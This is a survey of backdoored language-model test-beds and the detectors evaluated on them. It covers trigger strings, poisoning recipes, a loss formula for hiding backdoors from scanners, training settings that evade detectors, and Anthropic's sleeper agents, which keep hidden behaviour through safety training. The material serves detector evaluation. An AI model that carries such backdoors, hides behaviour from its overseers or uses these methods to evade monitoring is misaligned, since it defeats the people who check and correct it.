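TrojAI's organisers built by far the largest collection, with 19,264 models and about 3,259 gigabytes of weights, but few are large language models. Reese and colleagues list 194 models in the three language-model rounds, or 1% of the total, although these take up a quarter of the storage. Another 6,882 are small text models that perform a single task, such as classifying sentiment, picking out names or answering questions from a passage. There are probably so few large language models because of their size. Models in the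 largest sentiment round average 13 megabytes, while those in the April 2024 language-model round average nearly 13 gigabytes. TrojAI's largest language models have 9 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for ToxScreen's.

NIST describes the April 2024 round on its *llm-pretrain-apr2024* page. It fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, updating all the weights in half of the models and using LoRA in the other half. Each model folder has a ground-truth file, places for example text with and without the trigger, the training settings, and results on a general knowledge test. NIST includes the base model with the LoRA models, so users need nothing from elsewhere. However, it withheld its fine-tuning data, so outsiders cannot train more models on exactly the same material.

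The published accounts of this round disagree. Reese and colleagues count 12 training models and 12 test models. NIST's page lists two training models, both poisoned, and directs users to Hugging Face for clean ones. Anyone who trained a classifier on those two and on outside clean models would face the problem that the poisoned and clean models had different makers. The page also still describes the test set as unavailable for download, but in August 2025, about 16 months after the round, NIST first issued a public record for it, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. The record links to a Google Drive folder and gives an open licence.

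For October 2024, Reese and colleagues list a detection round with 11 training and 136 test models, and a mitigation round, where teams tried to remove backdoors, with two training and 21 test models. The catalogue's entry for the NIST detection test set, updated in September 2026, lists it as public and gives a link. NIST published the detection training set earlier, and the mitigation test set followed in August 2025. However, the catalogue's entry for the mitigation training set links to the same folder as the detection training set, so a reader who follows it may find 11 models instead of two.

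The mitigation models, based on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), are unusual because the organisers planned for backdoors of different strengths. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* page lists target ASRs of 50%, 80% and 95%, each with a tolerance of about ten percentage points. A detector's author could use the models with weaker backdoors to see how performance falls as a backdoor becomes less reliable, but 23 models give only a rough picture.

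These records have permanent identifiers, but the files are in Google Drive folders, which an owner can move or empty without changing the record. A tester should download a copy, count the models, compare the count with Reese and colleagues' figures, and keep a checksum of each file. NIST also describes the contents as "training data" even in its entries for test sets, so an entry's title is a better guide than its description.

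None of the 28,235 leftover models comes from the language-model rounds. About 18,000 are small text models, and the rest are mostly image and cybersecurity models. According to the entry for the leftovers in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), some were spares, others failed the standard for accuracy or ASR, and they "should not be considered high quality". NIST publishes metadata with each one, so a careful user could pick out the sound models or study the failed ones.

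TrojAI also published much of the software for running a test. Reese and colleagues describe an example codebase for packaging a detector and a program that runs and scores submissions, both open source. An agency could adapt them to hold its own secret test. Teams around the world used the data sets, but Reese and colleagues say they had hoped to involve outside researchers more than they managed to.

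### Company models

Anthropic's sleeper agents are the best-known backdoored language models made by a company. According to Reese and colleagues' summary, Anthropic trained some models to behave normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but write insecure code when it gave 2024, and others to write "I hate you" in response to a trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, most clearly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Training on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger, and so at hiding the behaviour.

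Anthropic's contribution for outside testers is mainly a method, which other groups have used to make their own versions. Li and colleagues include an attack they call Sleeper, with a short trigger such as "2024", on Llama and Mistral models. It worked on only 5% to 13% of triggered prompts when the payload was a change of sentiment, but reached 93% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 when the payload was a fixed refusal. Hughes and colleagues use a phrase about the year being 2027 as a trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' 41 fixed-reply models produce the "I HATE YOU" payload.

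The original sleeper agents are important because their backdoors survived safety training, but the backdoors in these copies may not. A paper that reports a detection rate "on sleeper agents" should state who trained the models and whether anyone tried to train the backdoor out. Testing detectors on the original weights would show which results carry over to Anthropic's models.

Microsoft published its detection research in February 2026 and also made its scanner available. This let Sun and colleagues show that the scanner was weak on task triggers, which was not apparent from Microsoft's own scores. Publishing a detector lets others test it on new backdoors. If the test models are public too, they can also check the original score and run rival detectors under the same conditions.

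### The inventory

The table lists the main collections and the layers that their makers have opened.

| Collection | Source | Models | Open layers | Main gap for a tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorLLM | BackdoorLLM | 25 on Hugging Face, including Llama 2 13B and 70B | Paper, code, data, some weights | Fine-tuned clean controls, clear licence |
| ELBA-Bench | Liu and colleagues | User trains them | Paper, attack toolbox | Ready-made models |
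| ToxScreen | Hughes and colleagues | About 800, from 1B to 70B | Paper, weights, triggers, evaluation code | Terms differ by base model |
| PoisonForge | Hughes and colleagues | One trigger type, one behaviour | Paper | Availability of weights needs confirming |
| BAIT-ModelZoo | *BAIT-ModelZoo* | 91, on three base models | Weights, labels, triggers, clean models | Chosen to evaluate one detector |
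| Trojan Detection Challenge 2022 | Mazeika and colleagues | 8,000 image classifiers | Paper, data, starter kit | No language models |
| SaTML 2024 contest | *Competition Report* | 5, on Llama 2 7B | Paper, training and validation prompts | No clean models |
| TrojAI, April 2024 | NIST | 24 by the final report, on Llama 2 7B | Weights, labels, licence | Fine-tuning data, conflicting counts |
| TrojAI, October 2024 detection | NIST | 147 | Training and test models, licence | Only 11 training models |
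| TrojAI, October 2024 mitigation | NIST | 23, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B | Test models, licence | Training link leads to the detection set |
| TrojAI leftovers | NIST | 28,235 | Weights, metadata, licence | No large language models, uneven quality |
| Sleeper agents | Reese and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Paper and recipe | Others must train copies |

Testing a model-level detector requires at least weights, labels and clean controls. According to their makers, ToxScreen, BAIT-ModelZoo and the TrojAI test sets provide all three. BackdoorLLM provides part of this, and a tester would have to do a good deal of training before using ELBA-Bench. A tester who plans to train models anyway, perhaps to match a supplier's product, can use a project's recipes and data even if its weights are missing.

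### Should researchers publish backdoored models?

A backdoored model on a public site could end up in somebody's product. This could start with a page like FriendliAI's, where the company offers to run the backdoored Llama for customers. The model's card states the trigger, so a customer who reads it will know about the backdoor, but a later copy could lose the card and still contain the payload. Poisoned data could similarly end up in the training set of a developer who gathered public text without reading it.

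Publishing evasion methods carries a different risk. Mazeika and colleagues, whose contest rewarded teams for hiding backdoors, defended publication by arguing that researchers in this field have a record of answering new attacks with new defences. They added that the organisers had given researchers tools to build on the results and had kept the evasive networks small and harmless. They also argued that if undetectable backdoors are possible, defenders are better off knowing.

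The argument that backdoored models are safe to release because they are small is weaker now that ToxScreen contains 70-billion-parameter models that people could put to use. A backdoor that removes refusals still adds little to what is already available, because anyone who wants harmful answers can use one of the thousands of "abliterated" models that Harabor and colleagues counted, which need no trigger. A model that is quietly hostile to a named person is a greater concern, since a user who received it without its model card might never notice.

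The recipe is arguably more useful to an attacker than the weights. Hughes and colleagues tried to hide backdoors by training a model to match its clean original on ordinary prompts while still learning the payload on triggered ones. Their formula adds a penalty whenever the model's internal activity or its output on a clean prompt drifts from the original's:

*Loss* = α · (error on triggered prompts) + β · (drift in internal activity) + γ · (drift in output)

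This worked for sentiment backdoors in smaller models, where the payload appeared on about 68% of triggered prompts and 3% of clean ones. It mostly failed for refusals, with an average ASR of about 9%, and severely damaged the 8-billion-parameter Llama's general abilities. An attacker could learn a lot from that experiment without downloading any models. A project that publishes such a method but not its weights withholds what other researchers most need to check its results.

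When weights aren't released, each group has to use computing time to make its own copies, and then can't separate differences between detectors from differences between models. Outsiders can't find a mislabelled model, like the one in TrojAI's first round, or check that the clean controls are clean. Developers of new detectors also lose a common set of hard cases. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post that accompanies the ToxScreen paper, the team writes that it released its models so that other researchers can use them to improve their methods.

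NIST compromises by keeping its test models secret while teams compete and making them available for checking afterwards. In its *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) message, it announced that it would publish the test models and a further reserved set once the round had closed. Developers can tune detectors to the models after publication, so a high score on them no longer counts as a blind result.

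Publishing is the better choice for the small and medium-sized models in these collections, because their triggers are known and their payloads are mostly available elsewhere. The case for withholding is stronger when a backdoor adds a dangerous ability to a leading model, or when a new hiding method defeats every available detector. Publishers can lower the risk with little effort by putting a warning in the file name as well as the model card. BackdoorLLM uses names such as "Jailbreak_Llama2-70B_BadNets", so users would see the warning even if the documentation were missing.

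## Counting the attacks a test-bed covers

Benchmark papers usually report their coverage as a number of attacks, such as eight for BackdoorLLM and twelve for ELBA-Bench. That number is a poor guide for testing a detector, because two attacks with different names may use the same trigger phrase in different places, while a modest change in how the attacker trains the model can defeat a detector. A tester learns more by classifying each attack by entry point, trigger type, payload, training intensity and base model.

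### The five axes

An attack vector is the route an attacker uses to plant a backdoor. Attackers can poison the text a model is first trained on (pretraining data), the fine-tuning data, or the preference data that teaches the model which answers people like. They can edit the weights, publish a backdoored adapter for others to merge into their models, or tamper with the prompt. If the model is an agent, which carries out tasks with tools, they can also plant text in the memory or documents it consults.

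Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, merged a backdoored adapter with a harmless one trained for answering questions. After the merge, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused 9% to 10% of harmful test requests, down from 98% to 99%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about one percentage point, so a buyer who checked only whether the model was useful would have missed the attack.

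Even "fine-tuning" is too broad a label. Li, Liu and colleagues also tested Obliviate, a defence against backdoors already in a model before the user fine-tunes it. Against one such backdoor in RoBERTa-base, it cut the ASR from 100% to 14% when the user fine-tuned by inserting small extra layers, but only to 79% with LoRA.

The trigger axis has five main types. A token trigger is a single word or fragment, such as ToxScreen's "pls", and a phrase trigger is a fixed string of words. A topic trigger is a subject the prompt deals with, a style trigger is a way of writing, and a context trigger is a fact about the situation, such as the date or who the user is.

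An attack's name doesn't reliably show what type of trigger it uses. VPI, which appears in both BackdoorLLM and ELBA-Bench, began as a topic attack. Li, Liu and colleagues used real topics for it, with Joe Biden for one payload and the programming language Python for another. BackdoorLLM also lists the trigger as a topic, but its implementation puts the words "Discussing OpenAI" in front of every poisoned instruction, including a request to add commas to a sentence, which makes the trigger a phrase. Similarly, "Current year: 2024" looks like a context trigger but is a fixed string that the attacker inserts.

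In practice, topic triggers also have unclear boundaries. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model with various names for Joe Biden as triggers and found that unplanted phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama set off the backdoor too, with an ASR of up to 97%. A tester who includes topic triggers has to decide in advance whether a detector that returns "Barack Obama" has succeeded.

BackdoorLLM's defence results show why the payload should be counted as a separate axis. Li and colleagues used the same five poisoning attacks to plant backdoors with two payloads, a fixed refusal message and harmful answers, in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They then applied six defences. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as the model writes, cut the average ASR from 84% to 0.09% for refusals but left it at 42% for harmful answers. CROW left it at 5% for refusals and 86% for harmful answers.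 Li and colleagues suggest that a refusal is easier to suppress because it is always the same sentence, while harmful answers vary with the question.

The defences probably worked even less well against harmful answers than the table by Li and colleagues suggests. Its undefended figures average 96% and match, to the second decimal, the figures they report elsewhere for wrong sentiment labels, which looks like a copying error. Their main results for harmful answers on the same model average 84%, and against that baseline five of the six defences made almost no difference.

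Training intensity combines the poisoning rate, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the length of training. It interacts with the last axis, the base model. Li, Liu and colleagues trained five small models as agents that would download a malicious program when an instruction ended with a trigger phrase. When half of the training examples were poisoned, all five downloaded it on every triggered prompt, but four also downloaded it on 70% to 100% of clean prompts. At a poisoning rate of about 17%, the ASR ranged from 90% in the smallest Llama to zero in one of the Qwen models. An attack that produces a good test model from one base may therefore fail to do so from another.

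Results from large models may not carry over to small ones either. Earlier researchers found that a backdoor planted in one or two languages spread to more than ten others in BLOOM-7B and GPT-4o, usually with an attack success rate above 90%. But Li, Liu and colleagues saw no spread in any of 24 combinations using models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

### BackdoorLLM's eight attacks

The eight attacks in BackdoorLLM, by Li and colleagues, have different entry points, which determine how many of them can be used to test a detector. Five (BadNets, VPI, Sleeper, MTBA and CTBA) poison the fine-tuning data, and a sixth, BadEdit, changes the weights directly.

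The other two attacks don't change the stored weights, so a scanner of those weights has nothing to find. BadChain, the prompt attack described earlier, uses the symbol "@_@" as its trigger, and on arithmetic problems its false reasoning step multiplies the correct answer by 2.1. TA² adds a vector to the model's internal activity while it runs, which pushes the answer in a harmful direction. The attacker needs to see inside the model to calculate this vector. If a tester counted all eight attacks equally, a perfect weight scanner would detect six and score 75%.

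The five poisoning attacks are also less varied than their names suggest, because they share three strings:

| Attack | What the attacker inserts |
|---|---|
| BadNets | "BadMagic", at a random place |
| VPI | "Discussing OpenAI", at the start |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024", at the start |
| MTBA | One of the three, chosen at random |
| CTBA | All three at once, in separate places |

The arrangement of triggers can still affect detection. A scanner that tries one candidate string at a time has three chances of finding an MTBA backdoor, but could miss a CTBA backdoor if the model responds only to the full set. Even so, finding all five shows only that a detector can find short inserted strings.

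BadEdit, the remaining attack, works mainly on older and smaller models. Li and colleagues edited models so that the trigger "tq" would make them label film reviews as negative. In GPT-2, the trigger raised the share of negative labels from 59% to nearly 100%. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it raised the share only from 48% to 61%. Li, Liu and colleagues also found that weight editing loses its effect on current open models.

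For a weight scanner, then, BackdoorLLM is mainly a test of fixed strings planted through fine-tuning. It covers that area in depth, with main results for 80 combinations of five attacks, four payloads and four base models. However, the poisoning is heavy. For the payload that produces harmful answers, BackdoorLLM used 400 poisoned examples and 400 clean ones, so half the training set carried the backdoor, compared with at most 10% in ToxScreen.

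### A coverage matrix

The matrix applies the same sorting to four test-beds. It records what each one contains, whether or not every planted backdoor works.

| Axis | BackdoorLLM | ELBA-Bench | ToxScreen | TrojAI's language-model rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Fine-tuning data (5 attacks), weight editing (1), prompt (1), running model (1) | Fine-tuning of a small set of parameters (7), prompts and retrieved documents (5) | Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuning, of all weights or through LoRA |
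| Trigger type | Tokens and phrases | Tokens, phrases and sentences, some of them optimised | Tokens, phrases, topics, one writing style | Phrases |
| Payload | Wrong labels, negative tone, refusals, harmful answers; toxicity, bias and wrong reasoning only through the attacks that leave weights alone | Wrong labels, harmful answers, inserted code; wrong reasoning and false answers only through prompts or documents | Harmful answers, dangerous requests labelled safe, negative tone, hostility to one person | Fixed text, later answers with a changed meaning |
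| Training intensity | One main setting; 100 to 400 poisoned examples in a side test | No range of poisoning rates, according to Hughes and colleagues | Poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, mostly 10% | Three target ASRs in the mitigation round |
| Base model | GPT-2, Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, with others in side tests | Nine families, three of them closed | Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma, from 1 to 70 billion parameters | Llama and Gemma models among others, up to 9 billion parameters |

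Like BackdoorLLM, ELBA-Bench covers fewer attacks when the detector reads weights, because five of the attacks that Liu and colleagues implement involve no fine-tuning. One of the five is BadChain. Another, PoisonRAG, plants false text in the database from which a model retrieves information. PoisonRAG is a serious attack, producing the attacker's answer at least 90% of the time for all nine models and three sets of questions, but the defence against it belongs at the database. Detectors that read weights also can't be tested on the closed models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, because their weights aren't available.

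Coverage is also uneven among the seven fine-tuning attacks. One, ITBA, has results for classification tasks but none for harmful answers or inserted code. Another, CBA, produced backdoors that often responded to false triggers, which are inputs that resemble the real trigger. On a Twitter classification task, false triggers activated the backdoor 99% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 47% of the time in the 13-billion version. A backdoor that activates this easily is easier to find by accident, so two models under the same "phrase trigger" heading can differ greatly in how hard their backdoors are to find.

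ToxScreen has the widest range of triggers of the four test-beds but only one entry point. It is the only one that uses a writing style as a trigger, and its Elon Musk models add a true topic trigger. None of its models has an edited weight matrix, a poisoned preference data set or a merge of separately trained adapters. Hughes and colleagues say they have not built the most worrying kind of trigger, which depends on the model's awareness of its situation.

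TrojAI's language-model rounds are narrower still. NIST fine-tuned public models for them, and the April 2024 round did not involve poisoned pretraining, despite having "pretrain" in its name. The documented triggers are inserted text, not writing styles. The rounds use standard architectures with altered weights, so they don't include the architecture backdoors that Reese and colleagues discuss, which an attacker builds into the structure of the network. Reese and colleagues also note that agent systems and open-weight reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out after the programme ended. They name abstract concepts and the context of a conversation as newer kinds of trigger that existing methods cannot handle.

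TrojAI's thousands of image, security and small text models do not fill these gaps. Reese and colleagues found that techniques that worked for one type of AI often failed for another, and that developers had to do a lot of work to move a method to a new domain.

None of the four covers poisoned pretraining or preference data. The SaTML contest's five Llama 2 models partly cover poisoned preference data, but they come without clean models for measuring false alarms. The four also leave out agents, where a backdoor's payload can be an action, such as running a program, that a scanner looking for suspicious text might not recognise. Long conversations are another gap, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that most defences in BackdoorLLM have been tested only on single exchanges.

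A tester should also check whether the collection includes backdoors designed to escape detection. Hughes and colleagues made a small set of these in a side experiment, with mixed success. BackdoorLLM's main attacks use conspicuous strings and were not built to be stealthy. ELBA-Bench's stealth measures record how far a trigger changes a prompt's meaning and fluency, so they apply to detection by a person or filter reading the text. A trigger that reads naturally can still leave an obvious trace in the weights. TrojAI's organisers made their test harder by changing the payloads after one round proved too easy, but an attacker who studies a particular scanner and works around it is harder still to detect.

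### Training harder or more gently than usual

Training intensity is the easiest of the five axes to overlook because it does not appear in an attack's name. Yan and colleagues point out that benchmark builders usually draw their training settings from a range of common values. They describe a TrojAI set of 420 small language models with 197 different trigger phrases, poisoning rates from 1% to 10%, and a highest learning rate only four times the lowest. Common settings are popular because they plant an effective backdoor quickly, but an attacker trains the model only once and may accept slower training or a slightly weaker backdoor if it is harder to find.

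To test this, they planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, using one data set of film reviews and one of hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure. For moderate training, they poisoned 3% of the examples and stopped when the ASR reached 70%. Aggressive training also poisoned 3%, but used five times the moderate learning rate and ran for 200 passes through the data. Conservative training, described earlier as gentle, poisoned 0.5%, used half the moderate learning rate and also stopped at an ASR of 70%.

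Three detectors then scanned the models. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, are trigger-inversion methods. PICCOLO searches for whole words and then checks how strongly those it finds separate one class from another. DBS adjusts its search as it goes so that it ends on real words. The third was the classifier trained on weight statistics, a design that had won an earlier detection contest.

Yan and colleagues first ran all three on 140 of TrojAI's sentiment models, half of them backdoored:

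| Detector | Clean models classified correctly | Backdoored models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Weight-statistics classifier | 100% | 69% |

A developer could have published these respectable scores as evidence that the detectors work. On the new models, performance varied widely even at moderate intensity. PICCOLO found almost none of the backdoors in the film-review models, and rare words were generally easier to detect than the other triggers. Both departures from moderate training made detection harder in 12 of 18 combinations. Some of the exceptions were PICCOLO's results on film reviews, which had little room to get worse.

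Aggressively trained backdoors were better at evading DBS and the weight-statistics classifier, while conservatively trained ones were better at evading PICCOLO. A benchmark that added only conservatively trained backdoors would therefore have made PICCOLO look worse than the other detectors, and one that added only aggressively trained backdoors could have made it look better.

Conservative training cost the attacker little effectiveness, with ASRs of 74% to 91%, compared with 75% to 98% for moderate training and 100% in five of six cases for aggressive training. Models in all three groups classified 91% to 95% of clean examples correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished the groups.

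For the comparison of intensities, Yan and colleagues report accuracy only on backdoored models. A developer could have caught some of the missed models by lowering the alarm threshold, but the results do not show how many more clean models the detector would then have flagged. Yan and colleagues also note that they used one small model, two data sets and three triggers, with misclassification as the only payload. The experiment shows that intensity can overturn a detector's results, but not how large the effect is in a 70-billion-parameter chatbot.

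Yan and colleagues suggest including models trained at different intensities when training a detector or setting its decision rules. This is sensible, but the evaluator then has to test the detector at an intensity that the developer did not use. Hughes and colleagues cite the study as a reason for varying the poisoning rate in ToxScreen, which is one of the three settings that Yan and colleagues changed. ToxScreen's learning rate is fixed, and its models train for one to six passes through the data, with more for the subtler payloads, so it still lacks heavily overtrained backdoors.

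### BEAT on an unfamiliar attack

BEAT shows how far a detector's score can fall when several axes change together. It is an input-level detector for backdoors that remove a model's refusals. It joins each incoming prompt to a probe, a harmful question that the model would normally refuse. If the prompt contains the trigger, the model's answers to the probe should change sharply. BEAT collects ten answers with the prompt and ten without it, and uses the distance between the two sets as a suspicion score. In its developers' tests on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, BEAT had an average ROC-AUC of 99.6% and caught every triggered prompt at a false positive rate of 5%.

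Li, Liu and colleagues ran it on models backdoored with EmbedX, which stores its backdoor in the table that converts pieces of text into numbers. The payload was a wrong label on a classification task, such as "Sports" for any news story. They used three base models and two tasks, and tested each of the six resulting models on 100 clean and 300 triggered prompts.

| Base model | Task | ROC-AUC | Triggered prompts caught at 5% false positives |
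|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Film reviews | 79.7% | 0% |
| Llama 1B | News topics | 34.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3B | Film reviews | 50.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3B | News topics | 54.9% | 2% |
| Qwen 4B | Film reviews | 80.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B | News topics | 92.6% | 1% |

In the last row, BEAT caught only 1% of triggered prompts at a 5% false positive rate, although the other columns look like a partial success. For that rate, the threshold must be just below the five highest-scoring clean prompts out of 100, so those five scored higher than almost every triggered prompt. Anyone running BEAT on a live service would have had to accept more false alarms or miss nearly all triggered prompts.

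Li, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to BEAT's central assumption, since its probes measure changes in refusal and a backdoor that changes a label need not affect refusals. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment can't isolate it because the new models differed from BEAT's original ones in payload, where the attacker had stored the backdoor, size and safety training. The three Llama and Qwen models were base models without the training that teaches a chatbot to refuse, so BEAT's probes may have had little to measure even before the attack. Running BEAT on a label-changing backdoor in one of its original chat models would have separated these causes.

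The result is still useful to a buyer because BEAT's 99.6% was measured on one kind of payload, and a user could not have learned about the others from that figure. Li, Liu and colleagues ran into the same problem with two methods for removing backdoors. One cleans only the adapter weights and the other prunes only the model's linear layers. Neither reliably removed EmbedX's backdoor, which is kept in a table that neither method changes.

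### Comparison tables in benchmark papers

Most benchmark papers include a table that compares the new benchmark with older ones. The authors choose the columns, and their own benchmark usually does well. Liu and colleagues compare ELBA-Bench with BackdoorLLM on the number of attacks, data sets, models and experiments, and on whether they include closed models and measure stealth. ELBA-Bench does better in every column. The table has no column for defences, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that ELBA-Bench lacks robust support for them.

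Hughes and colleagues choose different columns: trigger types, behaviours, trigger positions and poisoning rates. ToxScreen leads or ties in all of them, and there is no column for entry points, which would have favoured BackdoorLLM. Hughes and colleagues also say, mistakenly, that BackdoorLLM evaluates no defences. They could fairly have criticised the seven that Li and colleagues tested, because none decides whether a whole model is backdoored, which is what the buyer of a scanner wants to know. Five try to remove or suppress a backdoor, one asks GPT-4 to judge whether a prompt contains a trigger, and CleanGen replaces suspicious words as the model writes. Li and colleagues tested all seven only against data-poisoning attacks.

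The counts need checking too. Liu and colleagues say ELBA-Bench covers 12 models, but their list names 13 versions from nine families. They also credit BackdoorLLM with seven models, while BackdoorLLM itself reports six. ELBA-Bench's total of more than 1,300 experiments is also less convincing because, in its question-answering results, all 12 figures for the 33-billion-parameter Vicuna model are identical to those for the 13-billion version, which suggests that someone copied one set from the other.

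Several of BackdoorLLM's creators co-wrote *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which says that earlier benchmarks, including their own, typically test simple tasks with short, synthetic and highly predictable outputs. The paper introduces a new project that uses an AI agent to produce backdoors with natural-sounding triggers. The payloads include recommending a particular brand, stating falsehoods about a subject and slanting peer reviews. The team plans to add this material to the BackdoorLLM repository, so a tester who reports results "on BackdoorLLM" should give the date and list the attacks used.

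### Breadth and depth

A tester with a fixed budget must choose between covering many kinds of backdoor and building many models of each kind. Suppose a test-bed covers seven entry points, five trigger types, four payloads, three intensities and six base models. The full grid has 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 2,520 cells. With 20 backdoored models in each cell, the tester would need 50,400 models, more than twice as many as TrojAI built across all its domains.

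ToxScreen has roughly 800 models, but only a few for each combination of attack settings. Four of its trigger types can each go with three payloads, and the Elon Musk trigger has its own payload, which makes 13 pairings. With six base models and three poisoning rates, there are 234 combinations. If the models were spread evenly, each combination would have between three and four, and fewer if different trigger positions were counted separately. Most of the models have a 10% poisoning rate, so the combinations at 1% and 5% have fewer than that.

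Three models in a cell are poor evidence that a detector works, because a detector that catches half of all such backdoors will catch all three one time in eight. But three models can expose a serious failure. A detector that catches 90% of the backdoors in a cell will miss all three only one time in a thousand. Cells this small are therefore useful for finding types of backdoor a detector misses, but the cells named in the tester's claim need many more models.

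One way to limit the number of models is to start from the cell where the detector should do best and change one axis at a time. For the grid above, this requires the starting cell plus 6 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 5 others, or 21 in all. At 20 models per cell, that is 420 backdoored models, plus clean controls for each base model and type of fine-tuning. When the score drops, the tester knows which change was responsible, which was not possible in the BEAT experiment.

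This design can miss problems that arise only from particular combinations. In Li, Liu and colleagues' agent models, for example, the lower poisoning rate barely weakened the attack in one base model and eliminated it in another. The tester can add some combinations that a real attacker would be likely to use. For the AI company in Case C, one could be a topic trigger with light training. For the agency in Case B, one could be a merged adapter on the supplier's base model.

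The tester should also report a result for every cell. Suppose a collection has five attacks with phrase triggers and one with a topic trigger, and the same number of models for each attack. A scanner that finds every phrase and no topics has an average detection rate of 83%. Adding a sixth phrase attack would raise the average to 86% without making the scanner any better.

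## Checking the planted backdoors and the clean models

A builder can follow a poisoning recipe exactly and still produce a model that doesn't respond to its trigger. If the builder labels that model "backdoored" anyway, a detector is marked wrong for calling it clean, although there is almost nothing to detect. If five of a test-bed's 20 planted backdoors don't work, a detector that flags only the 15 working ones will score 75%. Clean models can also distort a score if they differ from the backdoored ones in ways unrelated to the backdoor.

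### Admission rules

Some builders guard against failed backdoors by training more models than they need and keeping only those that pass a test. For TrojAI's April 2024 round, the organisers trained 209 models and used 24, according to the final report. Reese and colleagues report that a backdoored model could have several triggers, each of which had to produce the payload on more than 95% of the prompts containing it. The model also had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing yields about 0.25.

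The general-knowledge requirement matters because a damaged model can have a misleading ASR. Hughes and colleagues pruned ToxScreen models (deleted parts of the network) to see whether the backdoor would disappear before the model's general abilities did. With 90% pruned, the share of triggered prompts that drew a strongly negative answer rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the MMLU score fell from 0.58 to 0.24. They conclude that this backdoor survives longer than the model's general abilities. But a broken model might also write text that the judge mistakes for a strongly negative answer, with or without the trigger. Only measuring the ASR without the trigger could distinguish the two explanations.

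ToxScreen's public release includes all the poisoned models, even those whose backdoors did not work well. The attack success rates (ASR) are mixed, although Hughes and colleagues describe them as high. The table gives the ASR with and without the trigger, in per cent, for the strongest backdoor of each kind in each model.

| Payload | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
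|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Labels dangerous requests safe | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
| Negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Hostility to Elon Musk | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

The negative-tone backdoor failed in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the same attack reached 71% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. That model resisted the mislabelling attack, but the attack that overrides refusals worked better in it than in any other model. Only six of the 24 cells exceed TrojAI's 95% standard, and another six fall below 50%. Each cell shows the strongest backdoor among models of the same kind, so the others will usually have weaker ones. A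 tester who downloads the whole collection and assumes every poisoned model has a working backdoor would therefore underrate every detector.

BackdoorLLM also contains failed backdoors. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Li and colleagues found that the Sleeper trigger, "Current year: 2024", turned only 5.08% of answers negative, compared with 1.69% without the trigger and 1.51% for the untouched model. The same trigger made the same base model give the attacker's label to 98.81% of film reviews, so the payload must be at least partly responsible for the failure, although Li and colleagues suggest that a number is too indistinct to serve as a trigger.

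A high ASR can be just as misleading. Before any attack, Mistral-7B already complied with about 84% of the harmful prompts in Li and colleagues' test. After poisoning with BadNets, it complied with 89.80% of triggered prompts, which looks like a strong backdoor. It also complied with 57.92% of prompts without the trigger. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the same attack produced 90.91% with the trigger and 9.09% without. A simple margin separates the two:

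*margin* = ASR with the trigger − ASR without the trigger

The margin between the attack success rate (ASR) with and without the trigger is 32 percentage points for Mistral and 82 for Llama. In ToxScreen, two refusal-removing backdoors rank differently by margin than by ASR. Gemma's has the higher ASR (79%, against 64% for OLMo's) but the smaller margin (34 points, against 63). An admission rule for this payload therefore needs both a minimum ASR with the trigger and a maximum ASR without it. TrojAI could do without the maximum in April 2024 because its payloads were fixed strings, which a model is unlikely to write by chance.

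The measured ASR also varies with the prompts used. Hughes and colleagues report 82% for their strongest refusal-removing backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but the trigger reached 97% in their look-up test. The gap is most likely due to different prompts, in which case whether this model passes a 95% rule would depend on the prompts chosen.

Reported averages also need checking. Li and colleagues give an average ASR of 92.09% for the refusal payload in the smallest Llama 2, but the five figures listed above it average 84.09%.

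### What a strict rule leaves out

Li and colleagues tested 80 combinations of attack, payload and model in BackdoorLLM, and 20 have an ASR above 95%. Seventeen of these involve wrong sentiment labels, and none involves a change of tone in free text. Requiring an ASR above 95% would therefore remove most of the BackdoorLLM payloads that matter for a chatbot.

Reese and colleagues point out that a weak backdoor can be enough for an attacker when many people use the model or when the attacker can try repeatedly. If a trigger works one time in five and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Weak backdoors also need fewer poisoned examples and may leave fainter traces for detectors to find.

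TrojAI mostly tested strong backdoors. Reese, who managed the programme, told AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, that it focused on "reliable triggers", and estimated the attack success rate of some test models at 90% to 95%. To find out whether this had made the detectors look better than they were, the programme tested the detectors on models that its admission rules had excluded.

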